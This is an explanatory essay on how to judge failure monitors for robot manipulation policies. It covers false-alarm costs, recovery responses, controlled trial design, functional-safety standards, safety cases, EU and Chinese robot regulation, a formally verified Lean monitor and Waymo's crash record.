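A team choosing a monitor by its published scores would probably not notice any of this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested five monitors on up to four data sets each, 15 combinations in all, and judged each combination by five measures of detection or timing. Three were versions of AUROC, one was AUCPDT, and one was the share of alarms that came before the horizon. A monitor passed a measure if the 95% interval for its result was entirely better than a reference value.

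The monitors passed on the five measures in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 passed when their cost was compared with that of never intervening. The 61 passes shouldn't be counted as separate successes, because the measures are related and share data, and the whole-run scores also benefit from failed runs being longer. Even so, the disagreement between the five measures and the cost comparison is hard to dismiss.

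The choice of comparison also matters. Five of the 15 passed when compared with random alarms raised equally often, but so did a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor, on all four data sets. If random alarms are themselves harmful, a monitor can do better than them without improving outcomes.

The monitors failed for different reasons. The progress monitor raised alarms too late. The SAFE-style monitor ranked runs well, but its threshold did not work on new tasks, where its false-alarm rate was 26.5% instead of 5%. A monitor that measured disagreement between π0.5's sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms was still slightly worse than doing nothing.

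Changing the response to an alarm helped more than changing the monitor. When the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, with either policy at its normal strength, no monitor was clearly better than leaving the robot alone. In five of eight cases, choosing the threshold to minimise cost set it so high that no alarm occurred in the test.

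### When a failure can hurt someone

These results come from a simulator in which all 262 failures were timeouts. The penalties are assumed and count only time and resets, so a failure that injures someone is penalized no more than a harmless stall. The study also tested only one recovery script, and a better one might change the conclusion.

A high cost of harm can reverse the sum. Suppose the harm from a failure costs $h$ resets on average, and an alarm prevents a share $g$ of that harm in the failures it catches. Each catch then saves an extra $gh$. A false alarm becomes more expensive too, because the fresh attempt might itself fail and cause harm. The break-even rate becomes

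$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,[\,c\,(T_f - t_d) + g h\,]}{K + \frac{p}{1-p}\,h}$$

With the OpenVLA-OFT figures from the worksheet, this gives the following affordable false-alarm rates.

| Average harm per failure, in resets | Alarms prevent all of it | Half of it | None of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 25.1% | 0.4% |

An average of 1 could mean that one failure in 100 causes damage equivalent to 100 resets. At that average, the monitor's actual rate of 7.25% would be worthwhile if its alarms prevented all the harm, but not if they prevented only half.

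As the last column shows, the high cost of injuries can justify a monitor only if its alarms prevent some of them. A higher injury cost does not make a monitor more worthwhile if its alarms come after the glass has landed, or if it catches stalled arms but misses dropped glasses. The formula also assumes that stopping is harmless. If an unnecessary stop can spill water or topple a humanoid, the expected cost of that has to be added to $K$.

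### Cheaper and better responses

Another way to make a monitor worthwhile is to limit the disruption from its false alarms. In PREFAIL, Shangguan and colleagues slow the arm in proportion to the predicted risk, from full speed at a risk of 0 to minimum speed at 0.5. In their example, an object fell from the plate at 0.86 seconds in a run planned to take 1.2 seconds. With speed control, the arm delivered the object in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8.

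A false alarm of this kind might delay the robot by a tenth of a second instead of forcing a reset, so many more of them would be acceptable. But this is one example, and the paper doesn't report how many drops the speed control prevented over a series of runs or how much it slowed safe runs.

*CheckVLA* corrects a robot's plan while the robot keeps moving. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated kitchen robot whose policy plans 50 actions, or five seconds of movement, at a time. A separate network predicts what the cameras should show if those actions work. When the actual images differ from the prediction for long enough, the policy rewrites the rest of the plan. The robot continues with the old actions during the rewrite, which takes about 0.3 seconds.

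The team disturbed runs by pushing or moving objects, pushing the robot, or shifting its joints. For each run that would fail, they found the irreversibility time, after which none of their rewritten actions could save the task. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the disturbance began to show and the rewritten actions could start before the irreversibility time. CheckVLA gave a timely alarm in 77.9% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%.

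The team restored runs to the moment of the first alarm and compared the outcomes with and without a single rewrite. The rewrite rescued 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. Both rates are needed to judge a response to alarms, since it can rescue some runs while ruining others.

Liu and colleagues also tried the system without artificial disturbances, and compared it with replanning at fixed intervals.

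| Undisturbed runs | Tasks completed | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning within a chunk | 61.4% | | |
| Replanning at fixed intervals | 64.8% | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| CheckVLA | 68.9% | 21.6% | 2.7% |

The middle row is a valuable control because part of the improvement comes from consulting the policy more often, which needs no monitor. On the main benchmark, CheckVLA completed 36.1% of tasks and fixed-interval replanning completed 27.6%, with about ten policy calls per run in both cases. Better timing accounted for 3.9 points of that 8.5-point lead. The rest came from how CheckVLA rewrites the plan and from a memory of earlier steps.

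CheckVLA's benefit also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a share $p$ of runs would fail without a response to alarms. If the response rescues a share $r$ of those failures and spoils a share $s$ of the successes, it changes the success rate by $p\,r - (1-p)\,s$. With the rates in the last row, the response raises the success rate only if $p$ is above 11%. For a policy that fails in 5% of runs, it would lower the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Because $r$ and $s$ might be different for a better policy, this estimate is a reason to test again rather than a prediction.

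Better alarms alone would not prevent most of the failures that remain with CheckVLA. In a sample of 140 such failures, annotators attributed 31% to a missed or late alarm. In another 24%, the situation was beyond repair before new actions could start, and in 14% the alarm was right but the policy misunderstood the task or produced the wrong actions. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

#### RoboMonitor's trials on a real robot

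Ajith and colleagues connected RoboMonitor to a program that starts a prepared recovery when the monitor detects a failure. They ran 40 trials with a real two-armed robot that packs reels into a tote, and 40 with a simulated robot that sorts tools.

| | Real reel packing | Simulated tool sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Failure events | 18 | 12 |
| Detected | 15 | 11 |
| Recovered | 13 | 11 |
| Unnecessary recoveries | 0 | 0 |
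| Tasks completed | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

This is encouraging evidence that a monitor and a recovery routine can work together on real hardware. There were no unnecessary recoveries in 40 real trials, but the true rate could still be about 7% per trial.

The trials had no comparison group without the monitor, so its benefit is uncertain. If none of the 13 recovered events would have resolved without the monitor, and each occurred in a different trial, the robot would have completed 22 of 40 tasks without it. But some policies retry a missed grasp without help. RoboMonitor also triggers the program's move to the next step, so switching it off wouldn't be a fair test. A better comparison would replace it with something basic, such as a timer and a sensor that checks whether the gripper is holding anything.

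### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Completed tasks and resets don't show whether a robot became safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep safety and useful work apart. Each test case gets a safety score $S$ and a mission score $M$. Averaged over all cases,

$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$
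$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{with}}$$
$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}$$

"With" and "without" refer to the monitor, and "perfect" refers to a system with no perception errors. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that perception errors cause.

Suppose a robot drops 10 glasses in 1,000 deliveries without a monitor and 4 with one, and would drop none with perfect perception. If each drop counts as 1, the monitor's safety gain is 0.006 per delivery and the residual hazard is 0.004. If completed deliveries fall from 950 to 900, the availability loss is 0.05. RESCUE's worksheet covers availability but not safety gain.

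The barrier-certificate test by Cao and colleagues did measure a safety outcome. The stop reduced exits from the safe region from 83 to 19 in 180 faulty runs. If each exit counts as 1, the safety gain is 0.36 per run and the residual hazard is 0.11. In the 30 runs with the weaker push, the stop produced no safety gain and reduced availability by 0.07.

Guerin and colleagues show how much the assessment of a monitor can change when a test measures the system's behaviour instead of the monitor's accuracy. In one test, a simulated car drives through a city and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A monitor stops the car if it detects poor images or implausible detections. In the other, a drone has to choose an emergency landing zone, and a monitor rejects zones that seem dangerous.

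| Test | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, judged by perception errors caught | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, judged by accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, judged by bad zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not measured |
| Drone, judged by the zone it finally chose | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not measured |

The car's monitor prevented only half of the accidents, about four of eight in 53 simulations, and cut driving time by 80%. When scored on perception errors instead, it caught about three quarters of them and appeared to interfere rarely. The loss of driving time was so large partly because the car never restarted after a stop, so one false alarm early in a run eliminated all the driving that would have followed. A car that could slow down and then continue would lose much less driving time.

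False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. If the drone's monitor rejects a good landing zone and no other is available, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road. On some images, the monitor reduced safety.

### A controlled trial on real robots

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes the natural next step.

That 2024 survey covers tests in which researchers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the unnecessary interventions. Only a simulator can repeat a scenario exactly. On a real robot, details such as how a glass sits in the gripper change from run to run, so researchers have to assign runs at random to use the monitor or not, then compare the two groups.

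The obvious design switches the robot's response to alarms on for half of the runs and off for the other half. A more efficient design keeps the monitor running in every run and randomizes at the first alarm. With equal probability, either the robot responds or the software only records that alarm and any later ones in the run. This is more efficient because runs without an alarm are the same whether the response is on or off, so they provide no information about its effect.

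Suppose the arm drops the glass in 2% of runs, and the monitor catches 80% of those drops and raises an alarm in 5% of the other runs. Engineers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the usual 5% significance level, if the response halves the number of drops. Randomizing whole runs would take about 4,600 runs, or 77 hours at 60 runs an hour. Randomizing only when an alarm is raised would take about 2,800 runs, or 46 hours, including the runs without an alarm.

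The trial also needs a third group, in which the robot makes the same response equally often but at times that don't depend on the monitor. If the response is to slow down, this group would show whether the timing of the alarms matters or whether slowing down now and then is enough. The trial still needs the group without a response, because the reversed monitor in RESCUE shows the risk of using the third group as the only comparison.

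Some runs in the trial will fail because the robot is set to ignore alarms that may be correct. The engineers should therefore use a plastic glass and, in place of a person, a padded dummy. They should also keep independent protections, such as speed limits and emergency stops, active in every group. Each activation of these protections should count as an outcome, because a robot that triggers them less often may be safer even if nothing breaks in any group.

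The main outcome should be hazardous events per completed delivery, including those caused by responding to an alarm. Recording has to continue after the run ends, in case a badly placed glass falls a minute later. Force sensors and object tracking are better evidence than video assessments, because an assessor can see whether the arm stopped and this could bias their judgment. The engineers should also record deliveries per hour, resets and the operator's time.

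Conditions change during a long trial as grippers wear and the light shifts. Randomising within short blocks of runs, separately for each robot and task, keeps the groups comparable. The analysis also has to account for the similarity between runs of the same task. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made this adjustment for the progress monitor, the upper end of the interval for its extra burden, measured in resets, doubled from 0.139 to 0.279.

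Before the first run, the engineers should set the policy, the alarm threshold, the response to an alarm, the main outcome and the number of runs. They should analyze every run in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if a network fault delayed the alarm or the robot failed to carry out the response, because such faults will also happen in use.

Evaluators should report the harm a monitor prevents in failing runs separately from the harm and delay it adds to successful ones. Robots often fail more in tests than they would at work, and a monitor that helps when 30% of runs fail may do more harm than good when 2% fail. With separate figures, a buyer can recalculate the net effect for the failure rate in their own workplace.

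## Arguing from monitor performance to safe deployment

Few people who have to approve a robot will have a controlled trial to rely on. They are more likely to have a benchmark result, such as "the monitor catches 95% of failures", and to need a decision about whether the robot can work beside people. Getting from that result to "the robot is safe enough" takes seven further premises:

1. The failures in the test resemble the ones the robot will have in use.
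2. The monitor catches hazardous failures as often as ordinary ones.
3. Its alarms come in time.
4. The response to an alarm works.
5. False alarms do no harm.
6. The monitor and the policy do not have the same blind spots.
7. Nothing relevant changes after the test.

Any of them can be false while the benchmark result is true.

### What remains after the alarms

Let $\lambda$ be the number of hazardous failures per 1,000 runs without a monitor, $c$ the share that the monitor catches in time, and $w$ the share of those in which the response works. If the interventions themselves cause $I$ harmful events per 1,000 runs, the remaining harm is

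$$R = \lambda\,(1 - c\,w) + I$$

The formula counts every hazardous failure that the response doesn't prevent as one unit of harm, even if no one is hurt.

Suppose the water-carrying arm has 2 hazardous failures per 1,000 runs, the monitor catches 60% of them in time, and the response works in 80% of those cases. Then 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 1.04 hazardous failures per 1,000 runs remain, not counting any harm from interventions. The table shows how a monitor with a 95% catch rate on its benchmark could leave this many failures. The numbers are invented.

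| What the estimate includes | Share averted | Harm left per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the benchmark's 95% | 95% | 0.10 |
| The monitor catches 75% of hazardous failures in use | 75% | 0.50 |
| Four in five of those alarms come in time | 60% | 0.80 |
| The response works in 80% of those cases | 48% | 1.04 |
| One false alarm in 500 causes harm | 48% | 1.14 |

The last row assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%, or about 50 unnecessary stops per 1,000 runs. The true figure is about eleven times the estimate in the first row.

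The formula is also useful for deciding what to improve. If we ignore harm from interventions, a perfect monitor with the same response would leave 0.40, and a perfect response with the same monitor would leave 0.80. A better gripper that halved the number of drops would leave 0.52, nearly as good as the result with a perfect monitor.

For a full estimate, $\lambda$ has to include hazardous events in runs that end in success. A benchmark based on task outcomes doesn't count these events.

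### Where the premises fail

A monitor can catch most failures overall but miss a large share of the hazardous ones, because hazardous failures are usually a small part of the test. Suppose a test has 400 failures, eight of them hazardous, and the monitor catches 374 of the 392 ordinary failures and six of the eight hazardous ones. Its overall catch rate is 95%, but its catch rate for hazardous failures is 75%. With only eight examples, the 95% confidence interval for the hazardous rate is about 35% to 97%.

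Test failures also tend to differ from later ones because engineers fix what they find. If testing shows that the arm drops wet glasses, they will probably change the gripper before selling the robot. A larger share of the failures in use will then be of kinds that never appeared in testing, and the monitor's catch rate for those is unknown.

A single trial can measure timing and response together. In the simulated arm test by Cao and colleagues, the automatic stop prevented 77% of exits from the safe region. That figure is an estimate of $c \times w$, which is more useful here than separate figures for detection and braking. But the team introduced the faults in this test, and the monitor had exact coordinates from the simulator.

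The harm from false alarms depends on what the robot does when it stops. For every 1,000 runs in the example, the monitor averts 0.96 hazardous failures and causes 50 unnecessary stops. Its benefit disappears if one in 52 of those stops does as much harm as a hazardous failure. That seems unlikely for an arm that lowers a glass onto a table, but it is a real possibility for a walking robot, since the prepared stop that Sun and colleagues tested on a simulated humanoid failed at about 29% of moments.

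#### Shared blind spots

Many monitors read the policy's own cameras or internal features, so whatever misleads the policy may mislead the monitor too. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of failures in a test where a person steered the arm and made mistakes on purpose. Suppose also that in deployment, 30% of hazardous failures happen because the cameras barely show the edge of a clear glass and the policy grips it badly. The monitor depends on the same images and misses 80% of these failures. If it still misses 5% of the other hazardous failures, its overall miss rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%.

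Safety engineers look for common causes, which are single events that disable both a machine and its protection. Examples include glare on a shared camera and a freeze of the computer that runs both programs. Engineers can test for them by causing each one deliberately and checking whether an alarm still goes off. A force sensor in the wrist would help with the clear glass because it doesn't depend on the image, but a second neural network trained on the same recordings might not help much.

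#### Changes after the test

Retraining a policy can change both how it fails and what the monitor's input features mean. Gripper pads wear out, and the owner may buy different glasses. Someone who has watched the arm stop safely for a month may also start standing closer to it.

Each change calls for at least a partial new test. Guidance on driverless vehicles from the safety company UL requires evidence of safety for the initial vehicle and for each software update. Developers can't drive enough test miles each time, so they have to combine analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests.

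### How many harmless runs show a low rate

Counting harm directly avoids the need for these premises, but it takes many runs. By the same zero-event bound as for missed failures, showing that the rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without harm. At 60 runs an hour, that is 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour shifts for one robot. If one harmful event occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 runs, and if two occur, it rises to about 630,000.

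A rate of 1 harmful event in 100,000 runs may still be too high. A robot that makes 480 runs a shift and works 250 shifts a year makes 120,000 runs a year, so it would average 1.2 harmful events a year.

The runs must also include the conditions in which harm could occur. A robot that makes 300,000 deliveries in an empty room provides almost no evidence about what happens when a child runs past. If the policy changes substantially partway through, the earlier runs are evidence about the old policy rather than the new one.

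### When alarms change the record

Once a robot responds to its alarms, its accident record understates how often the monitor warns in time. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 deliveries and would have dropped 20 glasses without a monitor. With the earlier figures, the monitor gives a timely alarm for 12 of these drops, and the response prevents 9.6 of them on average. Of the 10.4 drops that still happen, 2.4 had a timely alarm. An engineer who studied only the accidents would conclude that the monitor gives a timely alarm for 23% of drops, when the true share is 60%. If every response worked, the same calculation would give 0%.

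The stopped runs can mislead in the other direction, because a developer could describe all of them as accidents avoided. The log would contain about 510 runs in which the arm stopped and no glass fell, but the alarm would have been correct in only about ten of them.

Retraining on this log could make the monitor worse. If someone labels the stopped runs as successes because nothing broke, the monitor learns to treat a slipping glass as normal.

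A falling number of interventions is also ambiguous evidence of safety, because the policy might have improved or someone might have raised the alarm threshold. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

Engineers could randomly ignore some alarms in a padded test area to see what happens when the robot doesn't stop, but nobody should do this with a person next to the robot. In ordinary use, engineers can inspect the scene after each stop, for example by measuring whether the glass had moved in the gripper. They can also recreate the moment in simulation and let the run continue. Both methods estimate what would have happened without the stop, and either estimate can be wrong.

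### Functional safety

A monitor's benchmark scores don't translate easily into the terms machine safety uses for parts that detect danger and stop a machine. Functional safety is the branch of machine safety that covers protections that rely on a control system working correctly. Its main standard for machinery is ISO 13849-1.

Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous faults that automatic checks detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous faults:

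$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{\text{detected}}}{\lambda_{\text{dangerous}}}$$

If a brake circuit has 20 dangerous faults per 10 million hours and a self-test detects 18 of them, the self-test's coverage is 90%. The standard rates coverage below 60% as none, 60% to under 90% as low, 90% to under 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

Diagnostic coverage concerns faults in the equipment, such as a welded contact or a broken wire, so it would be a mistake to call a monitor with a 95% catch rate "medium coverage". But diagnostic coverage also weights each kind of fault by how often it occurs, which is worth doing for monitors too. If a monitor catches 95% of slips and 20% of collisions, and slips make up four fifths of hazardous failures and collisions the rest, it catches 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80% of hazardous failures.

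A performance level, from a to e, describes how reliably a safety function works. Level d, typical for safety functions on industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure of the function per million hours. The glass-carrying arm makes 60 runs an hour and has 2 hazardous failures per 1,000 runs, or 0.12 an hour. The monitor fails to catch 40% of them in time, or about one every 21 hours.

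The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the limit for level d mainly concerns random hardware failures. The standard deals with design errors through rules for developing and checking software. A learned monitor can miss a slip without any hardware failing, even if its developers followed every rule. Still, the nearly 50,000-fold gap explains why engineers don't let such a monitor replace an emergency stop or a safety scanner.

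### Safety cases

Functional safety standards do not cover many of the ways learned behaviour can fail. For automated driving, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls the traditional standards insufficient at higher levels of autonomy and recommends adding a safety case.

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. UL 4600 is a standard for judging such arguments for driverless vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. It lists the topics a developer must address but does not set a fixed test.

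The seven premises suit a safety case because each becomes a claim listed with its evidence, and a reader can see which claims have none. The top claim would be something like "this arm, at no more than 0.5 m/s, is acceptably safe when it carries water to adults in this canteen". Evidence from a laboratory with no people in it would clearly not be enough to support that claim.

A complete safety case doesn't prove that a robot is safe. UL 4600 describes its own requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient", according to GlobalSpec's summary of the standard. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, who led the work on the first draft, says that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of loss, not zero. Somebody outside the engineering team has to decide what rate is acceptable, and a monitor's catch rate can't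 determine that.

### Robot standards and the law

The rules for robots are at different stages.

| Rules | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, March 2023 |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current edition from 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Committee draft, not yet a standard |
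| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| China's mandatory humanoid standards | Mechanical safety, electrical safety, ethical design and more | Plans to write them are open for comment |

According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term is better here because the same arm can be safe with a sponge and dangerous with a knife. A monitor's test results likewise apply to a particular application, and can't be assumed to hold when the same arm is given a different job.

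Existing standards leave a gap for humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482, which is for personal care robots, doesn't address industrial settings. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes a draft standard meant to fill this gap. The draft covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not appear until mid-2028.

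A draft Chinese guideline described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is also consulting from 3 to 9 December on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so there are no mandatory limits to test a robot against yet.

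Research has the same imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with fewer about standards, and that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Some companies are preparing for certification anyway. Nvidia's Halos for Robotics combines safety hardware and software with a laboratory that helps companies prepare for outside certification (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*), though using it doesn't certify a robot.

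#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the latest changes confirms. The regulation sets health and safety requirements that machines must meet before being sold or put into service in the EU.

An EU law that took effect in July 2026 will move the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, and the general safety requirements apply in the meantime. But the regulation doesn't yet have harmonised standards for AI, which are the documents manufacturers normally follow to show that they comply. In 2027, a company that relies on a learned monitor for a safety function will therefore have a legal duty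 to make it safe, but no agreed way to show that it has done so.

Annex I of the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". This requirement clearly covers a monitor that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one that engineers train once and then freeze.

The law also covers changes made after the test. According to *EU Machinery Regulation*, by the certification firm Nemko, anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker didn't foresee, and so creates a new hazard or increases a risk, takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a full new conformity assessment. This could apply to a warehouse that retrains its robot's policy to handle glass.

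### What a proved monitor proves

Testing can cover only some of the situations a monitor will encounter, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which proves that a program always meets a precise requirement, from falsification, which searches for a case where it doesn't. Failing to find such a case doesn't prove that none exists. They also note that deep neural networks are hard to analyse with traditional proof methods, which makes most learned policies and monitors hard to verify.

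*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids this difficulty by proving properties of a much simpler monitor. The monitor receives six inputs: the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, whether there is an emergency signal, and the robot's operating mode. It compares them with preset limits and chooses an action.

| Risk level | Example | Action |
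|---|---|---|
| Safe | Person far away, normal speed and force | Continue |
| Warning | Person inside the warning distance, or robot too fast | Slow down |
| Danger | Person inside the stop distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a language that can both run programs and check proofs about them. The proofs establish that the monitor never chooses an action its rules forbid, that it lets the robot continue normally only when the risk level is "safe", and that it always chooses the mildest permitted action. These results hold for all inputs and limits. The proofs apply to the same code that makes the decisions, so no errors can be introduced by translating a proved design into a separate program.

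The proofs take the monitor's inputs as given. Suppose the warning distance is 1.5 m and the stop distance is 0.5 m. A person is standing 0.4 m from the robot, but a scanner with a dirty lens reports 1.8 m. The monitor assigns the level "safe", the robot continues at normal speed, and every theorem remains true. The theorems hold for any limits, so they would also remain true if an installer typed 0.05 m as the stop distance.

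Rashid's proof does not cover sensor data, and Rashid leaves checking the limits to whoever installs the system. The monitor also judges each moment separately, so the proof does not cover how long the robot takes to stop. The demonstration used seven scripted situations, with no physical robot or live sensors.

Within those boundaries, the proof rules out one source of error, which no number of successful test runs could do. If a learned monitor's alarm served as the emergency signal, the proof would guarantee that every alarm led to an emergency stop command. Testing would still be needed to determine whether the monitor raised an alarm when the glass slipped.

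### Waymo's crash record and freeway pause

Waymo's driverless taxis have outcome evidence that most robots lack. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of an expected 58.

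This is direct evidence of less harm, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The comparison depends on estimates, including an upward correction to the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more within single cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but its human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 68% fewer crashes overall, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. But it found the smallest reduction in San Francisco, at 35%, compared with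 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The evidence that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers is solid, but the size of the reduction in a given city is much less certain.

The record can't show how much any failure monitor contributed, because it compares whole cars with human drivers.

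It is also weak evidence about freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its human benchmark. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) attributes the ban to three cars entering an active construction closure on US Route 101 and a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents.

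The department called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If nobody was hurt, the closure incidents would not add to the injury figures, even though a worker could have been standing in any of those lanes. Injury figures can therefore reflect a new hazard only after it has injured someone.

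The ban doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Human drivers enter closures too, and the reports don't give a rate for either. Even a good freeway record might not show that the cars are safe around work zones. If the human rate of serious crashes were the same on freeways as on the surface streets where Waymo drives, about 14 million freeway miles without a serious crash would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower, but only a tiny part of those miles would pass an active work zone.

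The problem continued despite an earlier restriction and corrections that Waymo had made after similar incidents in May. Cars that share software can repeat the same mistake across much of a fleet, so a correction needs to be tested in the conditions that caused the problem.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough. It uses crash data only later, to check that process.

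### What a good monitor adds

Monitors can still help in a safety argument. In the running example, a mediocre monitor nearly halves the rate of uninterrupted hazardous failures, from 2 to 1.04 per 1,000 runs. It also covers a glass slipping in the gripper, a hazard that a safety scanner can't detect.

With a good monitor, engineers can also show a low rate of harm in far fewer runs, because they can test each part of the argument separately. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and passes three tests with no bad results.

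| Test | Bound from the test | Resulting limit on harm per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 ordinary runs with alarms recorded but ignored, no hazardous failure | At most 1 hazardous failure in 10,000 runs | |
| 300 staged hazardous failures, all averted | At most 1% not averted | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 15,000 deliberate stops, none harmful | At most 1 harmful stop in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit in the second row is 1 in 10,000 times 1%, or 1 in a million runs. The limit in the third is 1 in 5,000 times the 0.5% of runs with a false alarm, which is also 1 in a million. Together they limit harm to 2 in a million runs. Each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so this total holds with at least 85% confidence. Counting harm alone would take about 950,000 runs to show the same limit at the same confidence, instead of about 45,000.

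The saving depends on the premises. The 1% limit doesn't apply if real glasses slip in ways the 300 staged failures don't include. The tests are also demanding, because a single staged failure that the response didn't avert would raise the limit. But they are practical to run with plastic glasses and a padded dummy, and the results show which claim needs more evidence.

A monitor can also help detect changes in conditions. If its false-alarm rate has been steady at 5%, a work shift of 480 runs should produce about 24 alarms, and more than 38 would be unusual. A shift with 45 alarms is a good reason to look for a worn gripper, a moved camera or an unannounced software update, even if nothing has broken. The check works only if someone counts the alarms every shift and has the authority to take the robot out of service.
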